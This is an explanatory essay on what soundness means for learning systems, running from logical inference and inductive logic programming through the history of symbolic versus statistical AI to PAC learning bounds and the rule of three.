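# Soundness Guarantees and Machine Learning: Logical and Statistical Standards of Correctness, and What Practitioners Choose

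## What does it mean for a system to be sound, and can a method that learns be sound?

In logic and computer science, a method of inference is sound if every conclusion it draws is true whenever its premises are true. Researchers in symbolic AI, who build systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, have long asked for this property. In machine learning, a program uses examples to choose a rule or function, called its hypothesis, and its builders usually accept that the hypothesis will be wrong on some small share of new inputs. Researchers who study soundness guarantees in machine learning ask how far the logical standard can apply to learned systems, and whether the people who build and use them need it.

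A pattern of inference is sound if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true. For example, the rule "every number divisible by 4 is even" and the fact "12 is divisible by 4" together imply that 12 is even. This step is sound because it works for any number in place of 12. The reverse step, which infers from the same rule that an even number is divisible by 4, is unsound. It gives a true conclusion for 12, 16 and 20, but a false one for 14, which is even and not divisible by 4. A run of successes therefore cannot establish that a pattern is sound, because it may still fail in a case that has not been checked.

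A method is complete if it finds every correct conclusion. A program that applied the rule about 4 only to numbers below 100 would be sound but incomplete, since it would never derive that 104 is even. A program that declared every number even would be complete but unsound. A program that never concluded anything would be sound, so soundness is worth little without a useful degree of completeness. Logic can provide both. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) cites the standard example, resolution, a rule that combines two statements by cancelling a part that appears in one and is negated in the other. Resolution is sound and "refutation complete", meaning that if a set of statements contains a contradiction, resolution can derive it.

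Many programs produce outputs, such as sorted lists, that are neither true nor false. These outputs are judged against a specification, which states precisely which outputs are correct for each input. A specification for sorting requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in non-decreasing order. A list that breaks either requirement is an invalid output, and a sorting program is sound if it never returns one.

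### Deduction and induction

Deduction derives examples from a hypothesis, and Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, treat induction as the reverse, deriving a hypothesis from examples. The reverse of a truth-preserving step need not preserve truth, as the example of the number 14 showed, and they call inductive inference rules "clearly not sound". They illustrate this with two birds, Tweety and Oliver, and one observation, that Tweety flies. The hypothesis "all birds fly" explains the observation, but it also implies that Oliver flies, which nobody has observed. If Oliver is a penguin, the hypothesis is false even though everything it was derived from is true. Observing a thousand flying birds would not make the inference sound, since the next bird could still be a penguin.

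Muggleton and De Raedt consider two ways round this. One is to attach to each hypothesis the probability that it holds, given the evidence and what the learner already knew. With that label, they argue, an inductive step is "as sound as deductive inference", because its conclusion now claims only to hold in a certain proportion of cases. The argument assumes a consistent assignment of probabilities, and consistent probabilities can still fit the world badly. So the label may be a fair statement of belief and yet a poor guide to Oliver. (Statistical learning theory makes a different promise, a limit on the error rate that holds with high probability, known as PAC learning.)

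The other way is to accept only general statements that hold throughout the recorded data. "All birds fly" then fails, because the record does not list Oliver as flying and the method treats whatever is unlisted as false. This is a form of deduction about the record. As Muggleton and De Raedt point out, it gives no explicit guarantee about prediction, which is what most people want a learner for.

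### Three meanings of a sound learner

A learner that infers a rule about unseen cases from examples therefore cannot be sound in the way resolution is. People who ask for a sound learner may still be asking for something attainable. They may mean that its hypothesis agrees with the examples and background knowledge, that its outputs satisfy a stated specification, or that its outputs are true of the world.

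Inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules, makes the differences easy to see, because it defines success by entailment. One set of statements entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An ILP system starts from background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and searches for a set of rules H that meets two conditions:

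- B and H together entail every positive example (the hypothesis is "complete", here in the narrow sense of covering the examples);
- B and H together entail no negative example (the hypothesis is "consistent").

The same two conditions define the task in recent work such as *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026), which trains a neural network on millions of synthetic formulas to produce the rules.

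Suppose the background knowledge lists which of the numbers 0 to 9 are odd, which are even and which are prime. Someone has a property f in mind and reveals that 3, 5 and 7 have it while 4, 6 and 8 do not. Two rules fit, reading the arrow as "if":

- f(X) ← odd(X)
- f(X) ← prime(X)

Each entails all three positive examples and none of the negative ones, so each is a full solution. They classify 1, 2 and 9 differently. If the property was "prime", the odd rule wrongly accepts 1 and 9 and wrongly rejects 2, but nothing in the data or the definition of success counts against it. Many ILP systems choose the shortest hypothesis that fits, but these rules are equally long. Brevity is not a safe guide in general either. The principle behind it is that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler will do better on new cases. Cropper and Dumančić relay the objection that this principle,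 taken literally, is provably and empirically false.

A user can add a specification by writing constraints into the background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of a system that learns banking rules under the constraint that two companies with the same parent may never lend to each other. In the number example, a user who is thinking of primes but forgets about 2 might add the constraint that no even number has property f. The system must then reject the prime rule, which is true of the world, because it violates this specification at 2. The odd rule meets the specification and agrees with all the data, but it is false of the world.

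### What a logical learner can guarantee

An ILP system can use deduction to ensure that its hypothesis agrees with its data. Popper, a current system, repeatedly generates a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to rule out others. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) describes how this works. If a hypothesis entails a negative example, Popper can also discard every more general hypothesis, since those entail the same example. If a hypothesis misses a positive example, Popper can also discard every more specific one. With perfect data this pruning never removes a solution, and Popper can keep searching until it finds the smallest program that fits.

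In a February 2021 workshop paper, Nandi Schoots, Gavin Leech and Joar Skalse asked whether such properties make ILP safer than deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They concluded that ILP could have many of the properties they looked for "in its home domains", according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's summary, *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming*. The paper calls a learned model M weakly consistent if B and M together do not entail a contradiction, and strongly consistent if B, M and the positive examples together do not.

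These requirements are modest, since neither obliges the model to explain the positive examples and neither refers to the negative ones. In the number example without added constraints, the rule f(X) ← even(X) misclassifies all six examples and is still strongly consistent, because facts and rules that only assert things cannot contradict one another. The definitions matter only once the background knowledge contains prohibitions. The paper's method for imposing a specification is therefore to write it in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and add it to B.

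The better argument for ILP is that one can check the model after learning. To verify that a learned program satisfies a specification, one adds the negation of the specification to the program and runs resolution. If resolution derives a contradiction, the specification holds. Take the prime rule and the specification "every number that is both odd and prime has property f". Its negation supposes a number c that is odd and prime but lacks f. The rule and prime(c) give f(c), which contradicts the supposition. This three-line proof covers every number, including those outside the background facts.

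For neural networks, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. By one estimate, exact solvers in 2021 could handle networks of thousands of units, while approximate methods, which may return no verdict, could handle about 100,000. Verification is also NP-hard for logic programs, so ILP's advantage is practical. Its programs tend to be short, and a person can read them and delete an offending rule. Training a network usually imposes a specification only as a penalty traded against other goals.

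However, the paper concedes that ILP lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks. Deep learning had by then taken over fields where ILP once did well, such as protein-structure prediction. Some of the gap may reflect effort, since the paper counted about 130 ILP researchers worldwide and some 420 people at a single deep-learning laboratory. It also suggested that hybrids of the two would probably lose most of what made ILP attractive. ILP works only where data already come in neat symbols, so its ease of verification is limited to problems that someone has already turned into logic.

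### What noise does to the guarantee

In the earlier example, where two rules fit the data, the user could label one more number, 9. If the user correctly labels 9 as lacking the property, the system eliminates the odd rule and only the prime rule remains. If the user mistakenly marks 9 as a positive example, the system eliminates the prime rule instead and returns the odd rule, which agrees perfectly with its data. Because the guarantee requires agreement with the labels, a single wrong label makes the system discard the true rule, and Popper's pruning makes the loss permanent.

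With more data, the labeling error causes a different problem. If the user labels all ten numbers but still marks 9 wrongly, neither rule fits, and an exact fit requires an addition, such as a second rule that covers only 9. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes oversized programs with extra clauses for the noisy examples as the typical form of overfitting in ILP.

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, concluded that traditional ILP systems cannot learn the intended rule if any example is mislabelled. Cropper and Dumančić call that a common misconception. The disagreement is largely about what counts as ILP. Under the strict definition, ILP does fail on noisy data, for the reasons just given, but most working systems relax that definition and accept some errors on the examples in return for a better rule. Aleph, a long-established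 system, by default scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. FastLAS2, as described in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026), penalises a hypothesis for each example it fails to explain, with a penalty set for each example. MaxSynth, a version of Popper, minimises the number of literals in the program (its individual conditions and conclusions) plus the number of examples the program gets wrong, as set out by Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*. For the ten labelled numbers, the sum is as follows.

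| Program | Literals | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(X) ← prime(X) | 2 | 1 (leaves out 9) | 3 |
| f(X) ← odd(X) | 2 | 2 (accepts 1, leaves out 2) | 4 |
| f(X) ← prime(X) and f(X) ← nine(X) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The method chooses the right rule because it allows that rule one error. An extra rule with a single condition adds two literals, so it is worth including only if it corrects at least three errors. If 9 really had the property, the method would still choose the prime rule and so miss a genuine exception.

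Sharma and colleagues go further and attach probabilities to the rule itself. In their small example, the property holds for 2 and 5 but not for 3. They score the hypothesis that a prime has the property with probability 0.88 and any other number has it with probability 0.14. The data agree with the prime rule in two cases out of three, and a prior favouring accurate rules raises the figure to 0.88. The 0.14 rests on the prior alone, because all the examples are prime. This is the labelled induction that Muggleton and De Raedt proposed, and the label clearly depends on what the designer assumed.

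Errors in the background knowledge do more harm than errors in the labels, because soundness only guarantees conclusions drawn from true premises. Most ILP systems treat their background facts as perfect. Hillerström and Burghouts drop this assumption to learn patterns in satellite images, where the facts are an object detector's predictions, such as a 0.7 probability that a region contains a vehicle. Their system, Propper, prunes general hypotheses only when the share of wrongly accepted negative examples exceeds a set noise level. It can learn from as few as eight examples, but they state that it no longer guarantees an optimal program.

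Another approach replaces discrete search with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Evans and Grefenstette reported reasonable performance with up to 20% of the training examples mislabelled, but their method used so much memory that they could apply it only to small problems. *ANDRE* (2026) claims robustness to moderate label noise for a newer design of this kind. Both methods optimise how well the rules fit the examples instead of requiring them to fit every example.

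People still want checkable learned rules where mistakes have serious consequences. *World2Rules* (2026) uses Popper to learn safety rules for aviation. When a batch of examples is inconsistent, the system removes examples until the rest are consistent or discards the whole batch. It later deletes rules with too little support, and the resulting rules agree with the remaining data. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to learn, from examples, a table of how relations combine, then checks a language model's reasoning against the table step by step. Each approved step is therefore correct relative to the learned table. In both cases, people work to secure agreement with data, or conformity to learned rules, in the hope of getting closer to truth about the world. For any learned system, it helps to ask which of the three guarantees is available, what it requires, and who wants it.

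## How did AI come to have two standards of correctness?

People have argued over whether an AI program must reason soundly since the first proposals to build one on logic. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) described the "advice taker", a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, deduce their consequences, and carry out any conclusion that was an instruction. His long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. He held that a program cannot learn something unless it is capable of being told it.

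His example is a trip to the airport. The premises are that the speaker is at a desk, the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. Other premises are that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that "at" is transitive, so whatever is at the desk is also at home. From these premises and some general rules about wanting and doing, the program should deduce that it must walk to the car.

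When McCarthy presented the paper in Teddington, England, in December 1958, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that sound deduction could reach its conclusion. He objected that "at" is not transitive if it means "close to", that a taxi might be cheaper, and that the premises did not include when the traveller had to arrive. He thought a sound version of the argument would be many orders of magnitude more complex. Oliver Selfridge, who worked on machine pattern recognition, rejected Bar-Hillel's standard altogether. Selfridge had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and thought McCarthy's program should be judged on whether McCarthy could make it work as he wanted. McCarthy answered that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

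McCarthy's answer conceded a lot, because an advice taker with faultless logic but a false premise about the car could still send its owner the wrong way. Selfridge's test also covers the premises, since a program with bad premises will tend to fail in use. But a program can pass that test many times and still fail on the next trip.

### Neats and scruffies

By the 1970s the two attitudes had nicknames, "neat" and "scruffy." Abelson (1981), in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, attributed them to an unnamed colleague. Fass (1996) identifies the colleague as Roger Schank, who built language-understanding programs at Yale. Neats want things to be orderly and predictable, and in research they isolate a small problem that an elegant formalism can handle. Scruffies accept disorder and unpredictability, so they start from a large, messy problem and risk being called unprincipled.

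Abelson called the Yale programs, including his own, quintessentially scruffy, yet they were symbolic, so the division between neats and scruffies does not match the one between symbolic AI and machine learning. The programs used scripts, which list the usual events of a familiar occasion such as a restaurant meal. Abelson admitted that in one of them, SAM, a prankster could have entered a script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier. SAM had no rule against such a script, and only experience with real stories would have shown that the script was useless.

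*A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) also proposed a symbolic method that had little to do with deduction. A program would recognise an object by matching it to a stored description of a typical example and, if the match failed, look for an explanation. If a table seems to lack a leg, a chair may be blocking the view of it, and a chair that is much too small may be a toy. Minsky doubted that any compact logical rule could define "chair", because chairs resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no single feature.

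Abelson classed as neats the psychologists who wrote probabilistic models of learning in the 1950s. He thought their models were mathematically rich but applicable to very few problems. So there were scruffy symbolic programs and neat statistical models, and in 2017 neats and scruffies within the statistical camp argued over whether machine learning had become "alchemy".

### Graded belief in MYCIN

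McCarthy's programme also had difficulty with premises that are only mostly true. Belle's *Logic meets Learning* lists several sources of such uncertainty: instruments give wrong readings, modellers overlook relevant factors, and a claim such as "smoking causes cancer" does not hold for every smoker. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, handled uncertainty by giving each rule a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). One of its rules is that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus.

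MYCIN chained its rules much as a logic program does, but it also calculated a certainty factor for each conclusion. If a rule had a factor of 0.7 and its conditions had a factor of 0.8, MYCIN multiplied the two to get 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, it combined them as x + y(1 − x), so factors of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

The certainty factor MYCIN assigns to a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. If two rules rest on the same laboratory finding, the formula for combining their certainty factors counts that finding twice. David Heckerman showed in 1986 that certainty factors have a consistent probabilistic interpretation only under strong independence assumptions. MYCIN's reasoning was therefore neither sound deduction nor correct probabilistic reasoning.

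MYCIN's designers could also defend it by its performance. In a study that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had chosen them. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The sample was small, and the study measured expert approval because nobody had a specification of the right prescription. Still, it applied Selfridge's test with some care to a program made entirely of hand-written rules.

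### What McDermott conceded about deduction

Some researchers still hoped to write down everyday knowledge in logic and leave the rest to deduction. Reichgelt (1987) lists McCarthy, Patrick Hayes and Drew McDermott among the leading "logicists", though McDermott had just turned against the position. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott concluded that the project had made little progress because it rested on the false premise that a large part of reasoning is deductive or nearly so. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed but thought McDermott regretted the loss too much.

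In one of McDermott's examples, someone sees an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty. This is not deduction, because other causes could also have left the cup empty. In another, people make plans that they could not prove will work. McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, accepted that the cup example involves something besides deduction, but thought deduction was an essential part of the reasoning. He conceded less about plans, writing that one does something very like proving that the plan will work within a simplified model of the situation, and that other kinds of reasoning are needed to judge whether the model fits the world.

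McDermott had also attacked the logicists' main remedy, non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. In a puzzle he devised with Steve Hanks, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The program assumes that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and it should conclude that Fred dies. But it can also conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each outcome involves one change, and the logic provided no basis for choosing between them. McCarthy reported that his group had since found two formalisms that solved the puzzle. He called logic "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who designed a rival would reintroduce most of it.

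Other critics kept logic but limited its role. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared McDermott to a child who has reasons to doubt Santa Claus but does not want to believe them. They argued that deduction can show that each step of a plan is legitimate but does not propose or rank steps. They saw one advantage in logic, that it makes soundness explicit, and wanted some other process to find a line of reasoning and logic to show how it reaches its result.

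Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, pointed to a different limit of deduction, that it works well inside a consistent theory but cannot settle which of several conflicting theories to believe. He imagined several small theories about the safety of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on a given day. Each is consistent, but one entails that the plant is safe and another entails that it is not. Hewitt did see a practical advantage in deduction, because anyone can check a finished proof from its text alone, at another time and place, without knowing how its author found it. Modern systems that pair a learned generator with a mechanical checker depend on this property.

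### Learning by deduction

In the 1980s some researchers tried to restrict machine learning to deduction. Two 1986 papers, one by Tom Mitchell and colleagues and the other by Gerald DeJong and Raymond Mooney, set out explanation-based learning, in which a program starts with a theory of the subject and a single example. The program proves from the theory that the example belongs to some class, then forms a general rule from only the features that the proof used.

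Suppose the theory contains the rules that every number divisible by 4 is even and that every even number above 2 is composite (a product of smaller numbers). Given the number 12, the program proves that 12 is composite because it is above 2 and divisible by 4. The proof uses no other property of 12, so the program can store the rule "every number above 2 that is divisible by 4 is composite". The program needs only one example to learn this rule, and the rule is certain if the theory is true.

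The drawback is that the theory already implied the rule. The program now reaches the answer in one step instead of two, but it can't reach any conclusion that it couldn't reach before. It may not even run faster overall, because Steven Minton found in the late 1980s that searching through many such rules can take more time than the rules save.

A program that learns from data has the opposite strengths. Without any theory, given 12, 20 and 28 as composite numbers and 5, 7 and 11 as primes, it might guess that all even numbers are composite. That guess goes beyond the examples and covers numbers such as 14 that the stored rule misses, but it is wrong about 2. Deduction cannot supply what a theory leaves out, and researchers in speech and vision usually had an incomplete theory or could not write one at all.

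### Can a neural network be systematic?

Neural networks returned to prominence in the mid-1980s, and in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument against them as models of thought, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their main example is that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it by construction, because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule. A network can be trained to handle one sentence but not the other, so the theory that the mind is a network does not explain why people always have both abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network designed to guarantee both abilities merely implements a symbolic system.

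Paul Smolensky replied with a method for representing structure in a network's activity. Each word is a list of numbers (a vector), and so is each role, such as lover or beloved. Write j and g for the vectors for John and the girl, and a and b for the two roles. To bind a word to a role, one multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, an operation written ⊗, and then adds the results:

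- "John loves the girl" is j ⊗ a + g ⊗ b.
- "The girl loves John" is g ⊗ a + j ⊗ b.

If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the first sum by a returns exactly j, because the term containing b vanishes. The network can so recover who loves whom without storing the words as separate symbols. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts that can only be recovered from a state are not present in it, and so cannot cause what the system does next. McCarthy made a separate complaint in 1988 about the "propositional fixation" of networks, meaning that they deal with particular cases and lack general statements about all x. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) revives this complaint.

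Smolensky had shown that a network can have structure, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why it must. Later experiments tested what networks learn in practice. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands, including "walk twice" and "jump", and found that they nearly always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 the same researchers trained a standard type of network on a long series of small artificial languages. It then combined familiar words in new ways with few errors, though it still failed on kinds of sentence structure it had not practised. The 2023 result showed that neural networks do not always fail as they did in 2018, but a low measured error rate is weaker than what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, which was a design that rules the failure out.

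### Error rates on shared tests

Competition settled the matter in speech recognition and translation. From the early 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a probability problem. Given a sound recording A, their system looked for the word sequence W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability of those sounds if someone said those words, and the second is the probability that someone would say them. The group estimated both from recordings and text, and made little use of linguists' rules.

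From the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had its contractors test their speech systems on common recordings. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets one word wrong and leaves out another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. The score depends only on the system's output, so rule-based and statistical programs could be judged on equal terms.

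Translation followed after IBM researchers trained a system on the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament around 1990. Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations and nobody can fully specify them. In 2002 another IBM group introduced BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 1 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations.

In the 2005 contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Google's statistical system came first in Arabic-to-English translation with a BLEU score of 0.513. Systran, an established rule-based system, scored 0.108. From Chinese to English, the two systems scored 0.353 and 0.147. Much of that gap was real, but Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues reported in 2006 that BLEU underrated Systran compared with human judges. They also noted that the judges' favourite entry in the Arabic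 test, a machine translation edited by English speakers, ranked only sixth by BLEU. A community that adopts a shared test set makes its results comparable and also chooses what counts as correct.

### Is predictive success the right measure?

The statistician Leo Breiman described a similar division within statistics in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Most statisticians, 98% by his estimate, assumed that a simple random process had produced their data, fitted a model of that process, and drew conclusions about its parameters. The rest, along with many researchers outside statistics, treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well.

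Breiman thought the majority were mistaking conclusions about their models for conclusions about nature. One of his examples used data on 155 patients with hepatitis, some of whom died. Logistic regression, a standard model of the first kind, predicted the wrong outcome for 17.4% of patients held back from the fitting. Breiman's random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong for 12.3%. The two methods also identified different medical variables as most important, and Breiman argued that the more accurate method deserved more trust.

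Like McCarthy, the statisticians in Breiman's majority reasoned correctly from a premise that was not guaranteed, in their case the process they assumed had produced the data. Breiman's remedy was to test predictions. David Cox objected in a published comment that scientists often need to predict what will happen under conditions unlike those that produced the data. A low error rate on held-back patients does not show that a model can do this.

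Noam Chomsky raised a related objection to statistical work on language at an MIT symposium in 2011. He complained that some researchers counted it a success to approximate a mass of unanalysed data, and said he knew of no other science that had done so. A model might predict the next word well without explaining why languages have the structure they do. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which takes its title from Breiman's. He pointed out that search engines, speech recognisers and the leading translation systems all used probabilistic models, and argued that describing the facts accurately is also part of science.

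Norvig could also point to a result about Chomsky's best-known example. In 1957 Chomsky had used "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse to argue that probability cannot separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, since neither had ever occurred. Fernando Pereira showed in 2000 that a simple statistical model trained on newspaper text gives the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher. This refutes the argument from unseen sentences, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's demand for an explanation. He and Norvig were largely asking for different things, and someone who wants a usable translation can side with Norvig without first settling the science of language.

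### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Arguments for soundness now come mainly from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that because a network computes probabilities over possible outputs, it may choose one that violates a constraint, which is serious where safety is at stake. They see no rigorous alternative to neurosymbolic methods for ensuring correctness, unless one believes that larger networks alone will solve the problem. Some of their evidence is dated, since they rely on a 2022 study for the claim that language models reason unreliably. They also acknowledge difficulties with neurosymbolic methods. A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule may still break it, and may learn something other than what the rule's author intended.

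D'Avila Garcez goes further and calls for AI systems "that never hallucinate". His main argument is that errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning. A network that is right 99% of the time at each step, with independent errors, gets through 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time. He proposes extracting symbolic rules from the trained network and reasoning with those, because applying a rule exactly adds no new error. This works when the rule is exactly true, as in his example, the transitivity of "greater than" (7 exceeds 5 and 5 exceeds 3, so 7 exceeds 3). But rules extracted from a network are usually approximations. If each of 100 rules fails independently in one case in 100, all of them hold in only about 37% of cases, and applying them exactly does not raise that figure. He acknowledges that the extracted rules describe the network and are not guaranteed to be true of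 the world.

Other neurosymbolic researchers treat assurance as a matter of degree. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on a scale from networks trained with no stated requirements, which must be tested from outside, to networks whose architecture makes it impossible to violate a requirement. Systems that penalise violations during training and systems that are verified after training fall in between. The scale is more useful than a general demand for soundness, because engineers who use it must say which requirement they mean and how firmly it holds.

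The definition of "neurosymbolic" is also broad. Chiatti and colleagues include language models that call external tools, and Belle and Marcus leave open whether running Python code should count in the same way as calling a logic solver. With a definition this broad, critics of the statistical side can count many of its successes as evidence for their own view.

Advocates of statistical methods base their case on the messiness of the world. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle quotes Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who called machine learning "the only viable approach" for systems that operate in complicated real environments. He also quotes Terrence Sejnowski, who said that hand-written programs worked only in controlled settings, such as a tabletop of identically painted blocks. Sejnowski adds that human brains did not evolve for logical reasoning and people learn it only through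 long training, so large networks should be able to learn it too. Belle replies that testing for a capability such as deduction requires first defining it, and that logic supplies the definition.

More recently, the reply has come from results. Belle and Marcus cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a neurosymbolic success. It writes proofs in the language of the proof assistant Lean, which checks them line by line. With a companion system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into formal language. In July 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of that year's six problems, reading them and writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical English. It used no proof assistant, so the contest's graders had to read the proofs and decide whether they were right.

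## What does statistical learning theory guarantee?

The contests in speech recognition and translation ranked systems by their error rates on a fixed set of examples. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what such error rates imply about untested examples. Its central definition, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984).

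### Valiant's definition

Suppose a factory inspector passes a machine if it clears certain checks on a list of twenty, and a program must work out from past verdicts which checks matter. Each check has two outcomes, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records, far more than the program will see. Valiant lets the program learn from a random sample of records and judges it on further records from the same source. A kind of record too rare to appear in the sample will probably be rare later, so getting it wrong adds few errors.

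In symbols, let D be the distribution of records, c the inspector's rule and h the program's hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) when x comes from D. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every rule c in the class, every distribution D, and any ε and δ between 0 and 1, it returns a hypothesis h with

P(error(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the random draw of the sample from D, which the algorithm does not need to know. "Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Valiant also required the running time to grow no faster than a polynomial as the problem gets larger and as ε and δ get smaller.

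Valiant's original version was closer to soundness than the modern one. A successfully learned program never accepted a case it should have rejected, though it could reject a small share of cases it should have accepted. In the inspector example, a program can achieve this by first requiring all twenty checks, then dropping a check whenever the inspector passes a machine that fails it. The program never drops a check that the inspector requires, so its rule is at least as strict as the true one. Its approvals are therefore sound, but its rule is slightly incomplete.

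That soundness depends on the inspector applying a rule of exactly this form and, as with Popper's pruning, on the labels being right. Valiant mentioned a variant that allows errors in both directions, and it became the standard definition.

Valiant also argued that if secure ciphers exist, some easily computed functions cannot be learned in a reasonable time. If a cipher is secure, an attacker who has seen many messages and their encoded versions still cannot find a program that approximates the encoding, although anyone with the key can compute it easily.

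### How many examples are enough?

For a finite class of hypotheses H, the number of examples follows from a short argument. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The class contains |H| hypotheses, so the chance that any bad one agrees with every example is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

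n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, any learner that returns a hypothesis consistent with all of them satisfies the PAC guarantee, provided the true rule is in the hypothesis class.

The inspector requires or ignores each of the twenty checks, so there are 2²⁰ possible rules and ln|H| is 13.86. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, and the bound is 100 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 1,690 examples. The program can reach 99% accuracy after seeing less than 0.2% of the possible records.

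Greater confidence requires few additional examples under this formula. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 460 examples. Using a list of forty checks, which squares the number of rules, adds about 1,390. Greater accuracy requires more, because halving ε doubles the total and no finite number of examples brings ε to zero. The total also rises if no rule in the class fits the inspector perfectly. One can still limit the gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its true error rate, but the number of examples required then grows with 1/ε², and a gap of one percentage point takes about 84,300.

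### Where the promise falls short of soundness

After 1,690 examples, the factory can be 95% confident that its rule misclassifies at most 1% of machines. The remaining 5% allows for unlucky samples, which may produce a much worse rule, and the factory can't tell from the rule itself whether this has happened. Even with a lucky sample, the rule can still have a 1% error rate, which at 100,000 machines a year means 1,000 misclassified machines.

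The 1% is also an average over machines. If one model accounts for 1% of production, the rule could misjudge every machine of that model and still meet the guarantee, so the guarantee does not protect a customer who buys only that model.

The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. Suppose every machine that passed in the sample happened to clear check 7, which the inspector ignores. The program keeps check 7 as a requirement, and this does no harm until the factory takes on a new supplier whose sound machines all fail it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which neural networks learned simple reasoning problems. The networks were perfect on new problems from the training distribution but fell to chance level on another distribution. The paper proposes exact learning as a remedy, which requires the right answer on every input.

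### The test set and the rule of three

Practitioners seldom calculate a PAC bound. Instead, they train on some of the labelled examples and count the errors on the rest. The same theory applies, but because the learner chooses its hypothesis before the test, the class contains only that hypothesis and ln|H| is zero. With m test examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that margin is 1.2 percentage points.

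The margin is the same for a rule with twenty conditions and a network with a trillion parameters. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use this fact in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to handle a change of distribution. If labelled examples from the new distribution are available and played no part in choosing the model, the bound has no penalty for the model's complexity.

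Statisticians use the "rule of three" to bound the error rate of a system that makes no errors in testing. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. So 300 tests without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million such tests, and showing that it meets the one-in-a-billion failure rates required in aviation would take three billion.

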